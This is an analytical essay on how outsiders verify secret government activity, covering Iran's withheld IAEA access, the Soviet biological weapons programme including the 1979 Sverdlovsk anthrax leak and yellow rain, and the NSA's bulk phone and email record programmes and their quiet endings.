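Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the agency had still not seen the plant. Its confidential report that month said it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets in June 2025. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency has not seen the design plans either.

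The plant could be empty, wrecked or operating. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not say whether any nuclear material had been inside. The agency offered to begin by examining the design at an office in Tehran, which would not have required inspectors to enter a damaged tunnel. By November it had still not been able to examine the design.

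#### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran objects to normal inspections mainly on security grounds. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made them "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that such inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations". The agency replies that the war did not suspend Iran's legal obligations. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the agency's view that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

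The security argument deserves some weight, because even a government with nothing new to hide could reasonably fear another attack. An inspection that located the uranium would also identify a target, and two of the countries that might learn the location had already bombed Iran twice. The second round of attacks came only two days after indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva.

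But that fear explains less well why Iran has kept inspectors out of undamaged sites. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not affected, but it had been able to inspect only Bushehr during the period covered. Most of these sites were already well known, so a visit would reveal much less about where to bomb. Iran could also have given the agency written reports on its damaged plants, though a truthful report would still have to say where the uranium was. Iran's refusal is weak evidence that it is building a bomb, but it prevents anyone from confirming that it isn't.

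### What US intelligence says about weapon work

The inspectors' findings cover nuclear material and facilities. The separate judgement about whether Iran has decided to build a weapon comes mostly from intelligence agencies.

US officials repeated the central judgement of the 2007 estimate for years. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to do so. In March 2025 one of Clapper's successors, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She added that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003.

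That assessment was compatible with the inspectors' figures, because Iran could accumulate uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed without having decided to make a bomb. Similarly, it had expanded enrichment after 2006 while the agencies believed that weapon work had stopped. But Gabbard spoke before the June 2025 attacks, which may have changed Iran's thinking, so her statement is poor evidence about what Iran has done since.

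The IAEA cannot fill that gap alone. Even with full access to the declared plants, it might miss a small team working on a weapon design, particularly if the team used no uranium. According to the archive, Iran did most of its early casting and machining experiments with substitutes such as tungsten because it feared leaving traces that inspectors could detect.

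## Soviet biological weapons: a programme that outsiders missed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. American officials suspected for years that the programme existed but had little idea of its size until two of its senior scientists defected. Before that, the clearest sign outsiders had was a 1979 anthrax outbreak, whose cause scientists and governments debated for more than a decade.

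### Why biological work is hard to verify

The Biological Weapons Convention defines banned work mainly by its purpose. States may keep dangerous microbes and toxins for medicine and defence, but not "in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful ends. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same microbes, fermenters and drying machines, so an inspector who finds anthrax in a fermenter still has to work out what the staff meant to do with it. The State Department (2025) has covered Iran in its annual report on treaty compliance every year since 1993, but admits that it has difficulty telling permitted from prohibited work there.

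Soviet vaccine research had the same ambiguity. Military scientists developed a live anthrax vaccine from harmless strains, then made those strains resistant to antibiotics so doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* infers that the Soviet Union may also have developed resistant strains for weapons. Scientists could use the same skills for both, but the vaccine work is not evidence that anyone used them for weapons.

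Quantities of biological agent are small and can change quickly. Because microbes multiply, inspectors cannot balance inputs against outputs as they did with South Africa's uranium. A state could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a single vial.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including Russia and the United States, have a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and past programmes. The declarations are politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks them. In 2024 just over 110 of the 186 parties submitted one.

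### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals. A military microbiology facility called Compound 19 stood in the south of the city. Foreigners could not visit, and the first reports in the West came from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt that October. Early in 1980 the paper reported an explosion at a secret installation and a thousand deaths.

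*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) presents the declassified American documents. In October 1979 the CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. By about 1980 the CIA considered the evidence for an accident "circumstantial" but "compelling".

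The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with it gave details to scientists in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Some evidence fit the government's explanation. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. But the explanation required a large number of cases of intestinal anthrax, which is rare. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

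Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found the Soviet account credible. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, which came mostly from second-hand reports of what Soviet doctors had seen. He doubted the sources partly because they mentioned no intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported seeing nothing unusual.

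The timing also seemed to count against an accident. Experts then believed that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within two to six days, yet new cases had appeared in Sverdlovsk for six weeks. American analysts added contaminated meat to their own theory to explain the later cases. Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible" in 1988 and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. He also kept asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate in Sverdlovsk.

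### How the victims' map led to Compound 19

Meselson's team got permission to visit only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and went in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used an official list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

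They knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

Five men who lived and worked outside the affected area helped date the release. All had attended reserve training at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the release probably happened between those dates.

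The researchers obtained weather records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km from the compound.

Contaminated meat is a poor explanation for this pattern. People would have bought and eaten it across the city, not just in a strip that followed the wind on one day. Residents of Abramovo, the most distant village, lost sheep to anthrax but recalled no human cases. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, after the first person fell ill. A document mentions one sheep slaughtered on 28 March, but the researchers found no record of a diagnosis. Russian pathologists had also kept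 autopsy specimens, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

The six-week spread of cases was compatible with a single day's exposure. Experiments on monkeys and other primates had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and that smaller doses take longer to cause illness. At Sverdlovsk the longest gap between exposure and illness in a fatal case was 43 days.

The team could not explain why nobody under 24 appears to have caught inhalation anthrax. Critics also expected more victims close to the compound, but a cloud of spores widens as it thins, which left many people further away at risk. In the researchers' model, the dose along the centre of the cloud was 40 times lower at 3 km than at 300 metres, but the total dose across the cloud's full width was only four times lower.

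#### How much escaped

About 2% of the staff died at a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind, and the team used that death rate to estimate the size of the release. Under one set of assumptions about how people's susceptibility varies, a dose of nine spores would kill 2% of people, which implies a release of about 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. If the strain was less infectious and everyone was equally susceptible, the estimate was 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

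American intelligence analysts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped. William Patrick, who had spent decades researching biological weapons for the US Army, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The amount matters because less than a gram could have come from the permitted vaccine work that staff at the facility described. But a factory making anthrax by the tonne could also leak a gram through a vent, so a small leak doesn't prove that the operation was small.

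Meselson told reporters that the study was "definitive proof", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). That is a fair judgement about where the anthrax came from, but the paper left open what staff had been doing at Compound 19 and what caused the release. People involved in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had already told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Not all Russian officials accepted this. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official responsible for biological defence, said that nobody at the base had fallen ill. Yet the government's compensation list, compiled from KGB records, included five residents of Compound 19.

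### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Pasechnik said that much of its work was for weapons, including plague bacteria that would resist antibiotics. His account implied that the programme was roughly ten times larger than British and American intelligence had thought.

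Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. He later estimated that it had employed about 60,000 people at its height. He also described a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that the Soviet government set up after the Sverdlovsk accident to replace production there. Wampler and Blanton give the factory's estimated wartime production capacity as 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

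Satellites could photograph such buildings but could not show what staff grew in the fermenters. The civilian cover also forced analysts to pick out a few weapons institutes from a large pharmaceutical industry. By 1984 the United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme. The accusation was correct, but these obstacles led the United States to underestimate the programme badly.

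Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and an informant can invent a whole story, as Curveball later did. Pasechnik and Alibek were better sources because others could check what they described. They had worked at different levels of the same organisation, and British and American specialists visited some of its institutes. An American team also inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. Claims that rest on Alibek alone deserve more caution. For example, he had not worked at Compound 19, so his statement that it produced anthrax on an "industrial" scale was second-hand.

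Yeltsin's experience is another reason for caution about claims that a programme has ended. He recalled that after the Sverdlovsk accident Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had the defence minister order the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin, the regional party chief, believed that this had happened, but the laboratories had "simply moved" to another region. If he could be wrong about a closure in his own city, a foreign analyst had little chance of noticing the move.

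### Why the 1992 visits broke down

Pasechnik's evidence allowed Britain and the United States to ask specific questions. In January 1991 their specialists visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw equipment for testing clouds of microbes, and a laboratory worker told them that one institute was studying smallpox, but their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a fuller programme of visits. British and American teams could go to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, take samples and interview staff. Russian teams would then visit comparable sites in the other two countries. The three governments left the rules for military sites to later talks.

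The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994, after some preliminary work, and caused friction on both sides. Russian inspectors chose American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which had trade secrets to protect and had not signed the agreement. The Russians were suspicious of large, old fermentation plants, much as Western inspectors were of similar plants in Russia. The British and Americans thought Russia was still giving a false account of the Soviet programme.

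The process had lapsed by the mid-1990s because the governments could not agree on visits to military laboratories. Russia wanted strict reciprocity, including access to American military facilities abroad, while Britain and the United States wanted Russia to explain its past work first. The most important evidence was likely to be at Compound 19 and the two other main military institutes, which no Western team had inspected under the agreement.

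Both sides had real secrets to protect, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspections. But the principle of equal access also gave Russia a convenient way to avoid inspections. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, whereas Yeltsin had just admitted that Russia's had continued into 1992. The principle was reasonable for a permanent system but poorly suited to checking what one country had admitted.

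### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the United States made a very different accusation, that the Soviet Union was supplying toxins to its allies in Vietnam and Laos. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that there was physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people bleed, vomit and die. An American laboratory had found *Fusarium* mould toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

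Other scientists then examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they consisted mostly of pollen. Meselson worked with Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, and several colleagues to compare the spots with the droppings of wild Asian honeybees. The two matched in size, colour and mix of pollen grains. Many of the grains were empty shells, which are left after a bee digests the contents. Honeybees defecate in large groups while flying too high for people below to notice. The researchers were caught in one of these yellow showers in Thailand in 1984.

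Laboratories in several countries also could not reproduce most of the positive toxin results, and a US Army laboratory that tested many more samples could not confirm that toxins were present. *Fusarium* moulds grow naturally, so a trace of their toxins would not have proved an attack.

American officials replied that the attackers might have mixed pollen with the toxin to help it stick or to carry it into people's lungs. That would explain pollen in a weapon, but not why a bee had apparently digested it. The CIA later dismissed the innocent explanation for Iraq's aluminium tubes in much the same way.

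The charge still has defenders. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reviewed declassified records in 2007, emphasised the number of refugees who described attacks and the illnesses they reported. Defenders also cite the toxins that some tests found in the blood and urine of alleged victims, and argue that bee droppings cannot explain deaths.

That last point is correct, but it supports only part of the accusation. Some of the Hmong fleeing the war may have been attacked with other chemicals. But the yellow samples were supposed to be the physical proof of a toxin weapon, and bees are a far better explanation for them. Without those samples, the case depends on a few disputed tests and on refugees' accounts, which investigators often recorded long after the events. Wampler and Blanton call the accusation "unsubstantiated", though the United States has never withdrawn it.

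### Two opposite errors

For several years, Meselson wrongly doubted that an accident had happened at Sverdlovsk. The US government raised a false alarm when it presented the yellow samples as proof of a toxin weapon.

The Soviet government controlled nearly all the useful evidence about Sverdlovsk. The doctors' figures fitted the story about meat because officials had chosen what foreigners would see. Meselson gave that consistency too much weight, but he had asked for an on-site investigation, and he published the result when it proved him wrong.

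American officials had samples of yellow rain but did not ask how often the same spots appeared where nobody had reported an attack. If bees leave such spots all over the region, finding some near an alleged attack is hardly evidence of one. Samples from other villages would have been cheap to collect and could have exposed the problem before Haig's speech.

The US government's correct conclusion about Sverdlovsk also rested on some faulty evidence. The CIA thought it significant that the Soviet authorities had relied almost entirely on military forces to deal with the outbreak, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical response. The reports of an explosion and a thousand deaths were also wrong.

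The false yellow rain charge and the true accusation about Sverdlovsk came from the same agencies, and Wampler and Blanton suggest that the failure of the first probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the second. That failure was a fair reason to demand better evidence from the agencies, but it was not evidence about where the anthrax came from.

### The American case against Russia today

In April 2025 the State Department again concluded that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. The Arms Control Association reported a very similar finding in 2005. The 2025 report describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled" and adds that Russia can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.

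The published evidence is much thinner than that conclusion. It consists mainly of:

- costly renovation, still under way in 2024, at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons;
- Russia's failure to mention its military biological sites in its annual declarations;
- laws that make it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme;
- the lack of any proof that key Soviet-era work ended.

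These are good reasons for suspicion, especially given the Soviet record, but a country modernising a legitimate defence laboratory might also renovate the building and keep outsiders away. The report names no weapon, quantity or test and gives no level of confidence, though it mentions that more information may exist at a higher classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* had already criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

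Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. In November 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it. In June 2026 its defence ministry said newly declassified US documents supported the charge, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. Public-health laboratories also study such diseases, so the map is weak evidence of weapons work.

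Unexplained deaths can still raise questions, as they did in 1979. In October 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts of an employee's death at a Russian plague research institute (Atlantic Council, *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory*, 2026). The United States formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Plague researchers can catch the disease during legal work, so the death is not in itself a sign of a weapons programme. However, the Biological Weapons Convention gives international inspectors no right to investigate.

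### Talks on verification

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a legally binding agreement to add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. Both sides could cite the visits to Biopreparat, which had found suspicious equipment but had not settled what it was for.

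A working group is preparing recommendations for the convention's next review conference, in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. After the group's August session, with only five days of negotiation left, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a body to review new science, but strong disagreement over controls on trade in biological materials and technology.

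The group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told it that the convention still had no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any one government, including Russia or the United States, can block a recommendation to create a means of verification.

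## The NSA's phone and email records: secret collection and two quiet endings

Copying phone records leaves outsiders even less to see than growing bacteria does. From late 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, collected records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. Journalists reported on it, campaigners requested documents and customers sued, but none could prove much until a contractor leaked a court order in June 2013. The NSA also ended two of its programmes without telling the public.

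### What the NSA collected

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog agency within the executive branch, later described the phone programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). According to the report, certain phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. Each record held much of what appears on a phone bill, such as the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. A parallel programme gathered similar records of emails, including the sender, the recipient and the time.

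An analyst began with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and every number in contact with those in turn (the third). If each number has *n* contacts and none of them overlap, the search reaches this many numbers:

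*n* + *n*² + *n*³

If each number has 100 contacts, one seed leads to 1,010,100 numbers within three hops. Real contacts overlap, which lowers the total, but a busy number such as a takeaway's can link thousands of strangers. Officials said that the NSA had searched on fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. At three hops, even 300 seeds could reach a large share of the country. In January 2014 President Obama limited analysts to two hops, which cuts the total in this example to 10,100.

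### How a secret court read the law

At first the NSA collected the phone records on the president's authority alone, which he renewed every 30 to 45 days. The government then sought approval for its programmes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only from government lawyers. Congress had created the court in 1978 to approve surveillance of individual targets. The court approved the bulk collection of internet records in 2004 and of phone records in May 2006.

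The phone programme relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that all call records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts could find those calls only by searching the whole set. The court agreed, and also relied on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, since they give those numbers to the phone company.

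Three of the Board's five members thought this reading of Section 215 was wrong, and the other two dissented from that conclusion. The majority objected that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the word "relevant" sets no limit if it covers everything. They also said that the law covered records a company already had, not new ones supplied daily, and that it gave the power to the FBI, not the NSA.

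Nobody could have learned of the court's interpretation by reading the statute. The court issued its first opinion explaining that interpretation on 29 August 2013, more than seven years after approving the programme, and published it the following month. Congress had twice extended Section 215 in the meantime, and the government argued that this amounted to consent. But many members did not know what they were extending. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not give other representatives a government paper describing the programme.

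The judges themselves depended on what the NSA told them, and for almost three years they supervised a programme that did not work as described. In January 2009 they learned that the agency had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the required test of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The Board later blamed such violations on the programme's size and technical complexity, and found no significant intentional misuse.

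### Why outsiders could not prove it

USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls with the help of AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth denied having such an arrangement, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had taken part. The main claim was right, but outsiders could not prove it for seven years.

#### Standing

To sue in an American federal court, people must have standing, which means showing that the conduct they object to has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human-rights organisations challenged Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages through American companies without a separate warrant for each target. The plaintiffs regularly spoke in confidence to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to target.

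The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four in February 2013. The majority held that harm had to be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs were relying on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another power, that the secret court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would pick up their own conversations. The plaintiffs had also paid to travel abroad so that they could talk in person, but the majority said people could not create standing by spending money because they feared surveillance.

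Each of those steps was uncertain only because the government kept the facts secret. The plaintiffs needed evidence of surveillance before they could sue, but a court was one of the few places where they might have obtained it. The majority replied that somebody would be able to challenge the law because the government had to notify anyone it prosecuted with evidence from such surveillance, as its lawyer had assured the justices. But prosecutors were not giving notice when they had obtained evidence indirectly through Section 702, and they began doing so only in October 2013, after the leaks.

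#### The denial to the Senate

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Wyden's office had sent the question the day before. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". After the leak, he first called this the "least untruthful" reply he could give in public, and later told the committee's chair that he had not been thinking of Section 215.

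Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but he could not say so without revealing classified information. His staff privately asked Clapper's office to correct the record, and the office declined. In 2011 Wyden had warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act. An attentive listener could have concluded from this warning that something was wrong, but could not have identified the problem.

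#### Neither confirm nor deny

Americans can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist if the answer itself would reveal a secret. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency would not say whether it had any.

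In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the NSA's Glomar response to lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The lawyers had asked whether the agency had intercepted their communications under a programme that President Bush had already acknowledged. The court reasoned that this acknowledgement did not require the agency to say whom it had targeted.

A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it holds records, is not evidence either way. The agency has to give the same reply in both cases, since otherwise the refusal would reveal the answer. This is sensible when a foreign spy might be asking, but it leaves an innocent citizen with no evidence to take to court.

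#### State secrets

The government can also withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out this state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. In 1948, a B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers who died sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report, but the Air Force said that releasing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. It warned judges not to insist on seeing such a document, even in private, once they are satisfied that there is a reasonable danger to national security.

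The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, but it did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud. An appeals court refused in 2005 because it thought officials could reasonably have feared revealing something about the aircraft or its mission.

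That explanation is possible, but the report was far more useful to the widows than to a foreign spy. The case shows that a court can accept a weak claim of privilege and that outsiders may have to wait half a century to find out, though one case doesn't show that most such claims are abusive. The privilege also blocked lawsuits over NSA surveillance. AT&T customers sued the agency in 2008, and in 2019, six years after the leaks, a judge dismissed their claims because deciding whether they had standing would expose secrets.

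### What the leaked order proved

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published an order from the secret court, leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It required a Verizon subsidiary serving businesses to hand over all its call records, including those of local calls, every day for about three months. The government confirmed that the order was real. Snowden's files covered much else, including suspected tampering with cryptography standards, but few of them were as easy to use in court as this order.

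The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, happened to be a customer of that subsidiary, so it no longer had to guess whether the NSA was collecting its records. It sued within a week. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York agreed that the group had standing and ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

In August 2015, however, the appeals court in Washington overturned a ruling against the programme because the plaintiffs used Verizon Wireless, a different company from the one named in the leak, and had not sufficiently shown that the NSA collected its records. Although the leak had proved that a huge programme existed, the court accepted it as proof of collection from only the named company for one period.

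Official confirmation mattered as much as the leak, because courts generally don't treat a leaked document as an admission by the government. Officials then declassified much more, but the Board noted that nearly all these releases concerned programmes that had already leaked. We can therefore learn little from them about how open the government would be without a leak.

### The 54 cases

Within weeks, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, defended the surveillance by saying it had helped in 54 terrorism cases around the world. That figure combined two very different programmes. Alexander said Section 702 had contributed to 53 of the cases, while officials said the phone records had contributed to only 12. When Senator Patrick Leahy questioned him in October 2013, Alexander agreed that only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection to the United States, and that the phone records had been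 decisive in one or two at most.

The word "contributed" was also vague, because it could describe a search that only confirmed what the FBI already knew and did not change how the case ended.

The Board was well placed to check. A week after the leak, thirteen senators had asked it to investigate. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, FBI, CIA and other agencies, watched a demonstration of the phone database, and read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. They also questioned outside experts and former judges of the surveillance court. The intelligence agencies could correct the facts in a draft about the programme's effectiveness, but they did not see the Board's conclusions about effectiveness. The Board said that removing classified material from its report had not altered its analysis.

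PCLOB examined whether the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which it had. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise the programme mostly produced extra leads on known suspects, largely duplicating the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American link.

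The Board's failure to find a good case is strong evidence, even though the public cannot read the files, because the agencies had every reason to show it their best ones. Other people with access to secret material reached compatible conclusions. President Obama's review group had found in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. The suspect in the Board's one case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali armed group. In 2020 an appeals court that had read the classified file upheld his conviction because the evidence at trial did not depend on the phone programme. The court added that any public impression to the contrary was inconsistent with the classified record.

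The Board did not simply oppose surveillance. In July 2014, after a similar review, it found that Section 702 had been valuable against terrorism.

The programme's defenders had a better argument than the 54 cases, which was that an empty search of the phone records could reassure officials that a foreign plotter had no accomplices in the United States. Clapper called this "peace of mind". The Board accepted that it had some value, but questioned whether it justified collecting everybody's records. The reassurance also depended on how complete the records were. In February 2014 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was getting less than 30% of American call records, partly because it had failed to keep up with mobile phones. A search could therefore have missed a plotter who used only an uncovered network, though one who made many calls on different networks might still have shown up.

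### The email programme, which ended in 2011

The NSA had been collecting email records in bulk under the court's orders, and stopped in December 2011. The government had never told the public about this collection, so nobody outside the government noticed that it had ended. In June 2013 the Guardian published documents describing it, and Clapper's spokesman confirmed that the government had ended it in 2011 for "operational and resource reasons" and had not restarted it. Wyden and another senator, Mark Udall, said they had pressed the agencies for evidence that the programme worked and received none.

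In November 2015 the New York Times reported on a document it had obtained by suing the NSA, which suggested that there was more to the closure than a failed programme ending under pressure from Congress. In it, the agency's inspector general listed four reasons for the closure. Censors had blacked out three, but the fourth was that other legal powers could meet some of the same needs.

The document mentioned two of those powers: Section 702 and collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 order by President Reagan that lets agencies spy overseas without the surveillance court's approval. American emails often travel through foreign cables or sit on foreign servers, so the NSA can pick up many of them there. A rule change in November 2010, thirteen months before the domestic programme ended, had also let its analysts follow chains of contacts through Americans' addresses in data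 gathered abroad.

The spokesman's statement was therefore accurate but left out something many readers would have wanted to know. The 2007 estimate on Iran had a similar problem, since its account of a halted "nuclear weapons program" did not cover Iran's declared enrichment. The inspector general wrote only that the other powers could satisfy "certain" requirements, so it is unclear how much of the old programme they replaced. The senators may also have been right that the old programme was not worth keeping, since an agency has more reason to give up a weak programme when it has another way to do the job.

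### The phone programme, which stopped twice

After a public debate, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk that November, on the date Congress had publicly set. Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a target the court had approved.

The reformed programme still collected many records. According to the technology news outlet FCW, the government collected more than 434 million from 11 targets in 2018, although some were duplicates. That averages about 39 million per target.

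In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the new law since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it was not entitled to receive. It did not say that the programme was ending. In early March 2019 Luke Murry, an adviser to the Republican leader in the House, mentioned on a podcast that the government had not used the programme for six months. The leader's spokesman then said that Murry had not been speaking for the administration.

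Official confirmation took another five months. PCLOB cites a letter of 14 August 2019 in which Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the NSA had suspended the programme and deleted the records.

Exactly when the programme stopped is still slightly uncertain. In its February 2020 report on the reformed programme, PCLOB put the suspension in "early 2019", while Murry's remark implied that the NSA had stopped using the system around September 2018. The Board's chairman recalled in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that the programme was still active when the Board began its review in January 2019. Murry may have got the timing wrong, or analysts may have stopped using the data before the NSA formally stopped collecting it.

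The NSA's reasons for giving up the call records programme are clear from the Board's figures. PCLOB put the cost at over $100 million in three years and described repeated errors that the agency could not permanently fix. The call records appeared in 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The programme therefore cost more than $50 million for each report with new information. After one of these reports, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number that the authorities already knew, and it led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

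The evidence that the phone records programme ended is much better than the evidence for the end of the email programme. Coats's letter was official and specific, and the Board examined the system from inside. Klein also reported that the NSA had taken the collection equipment out of service, which would make a quiet restart harder. While the programme was suspended, the Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the legal power permanently, but Congress let Section 215 lapse in March 2020.

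### Ending a programme and ending an activity

A programme has a name, a budget, a legal basis and usually a start date. A government can end one completely, and truthfully say so, while continuing the same activity, such as tracing whom Americans call and write to, under another name or law.

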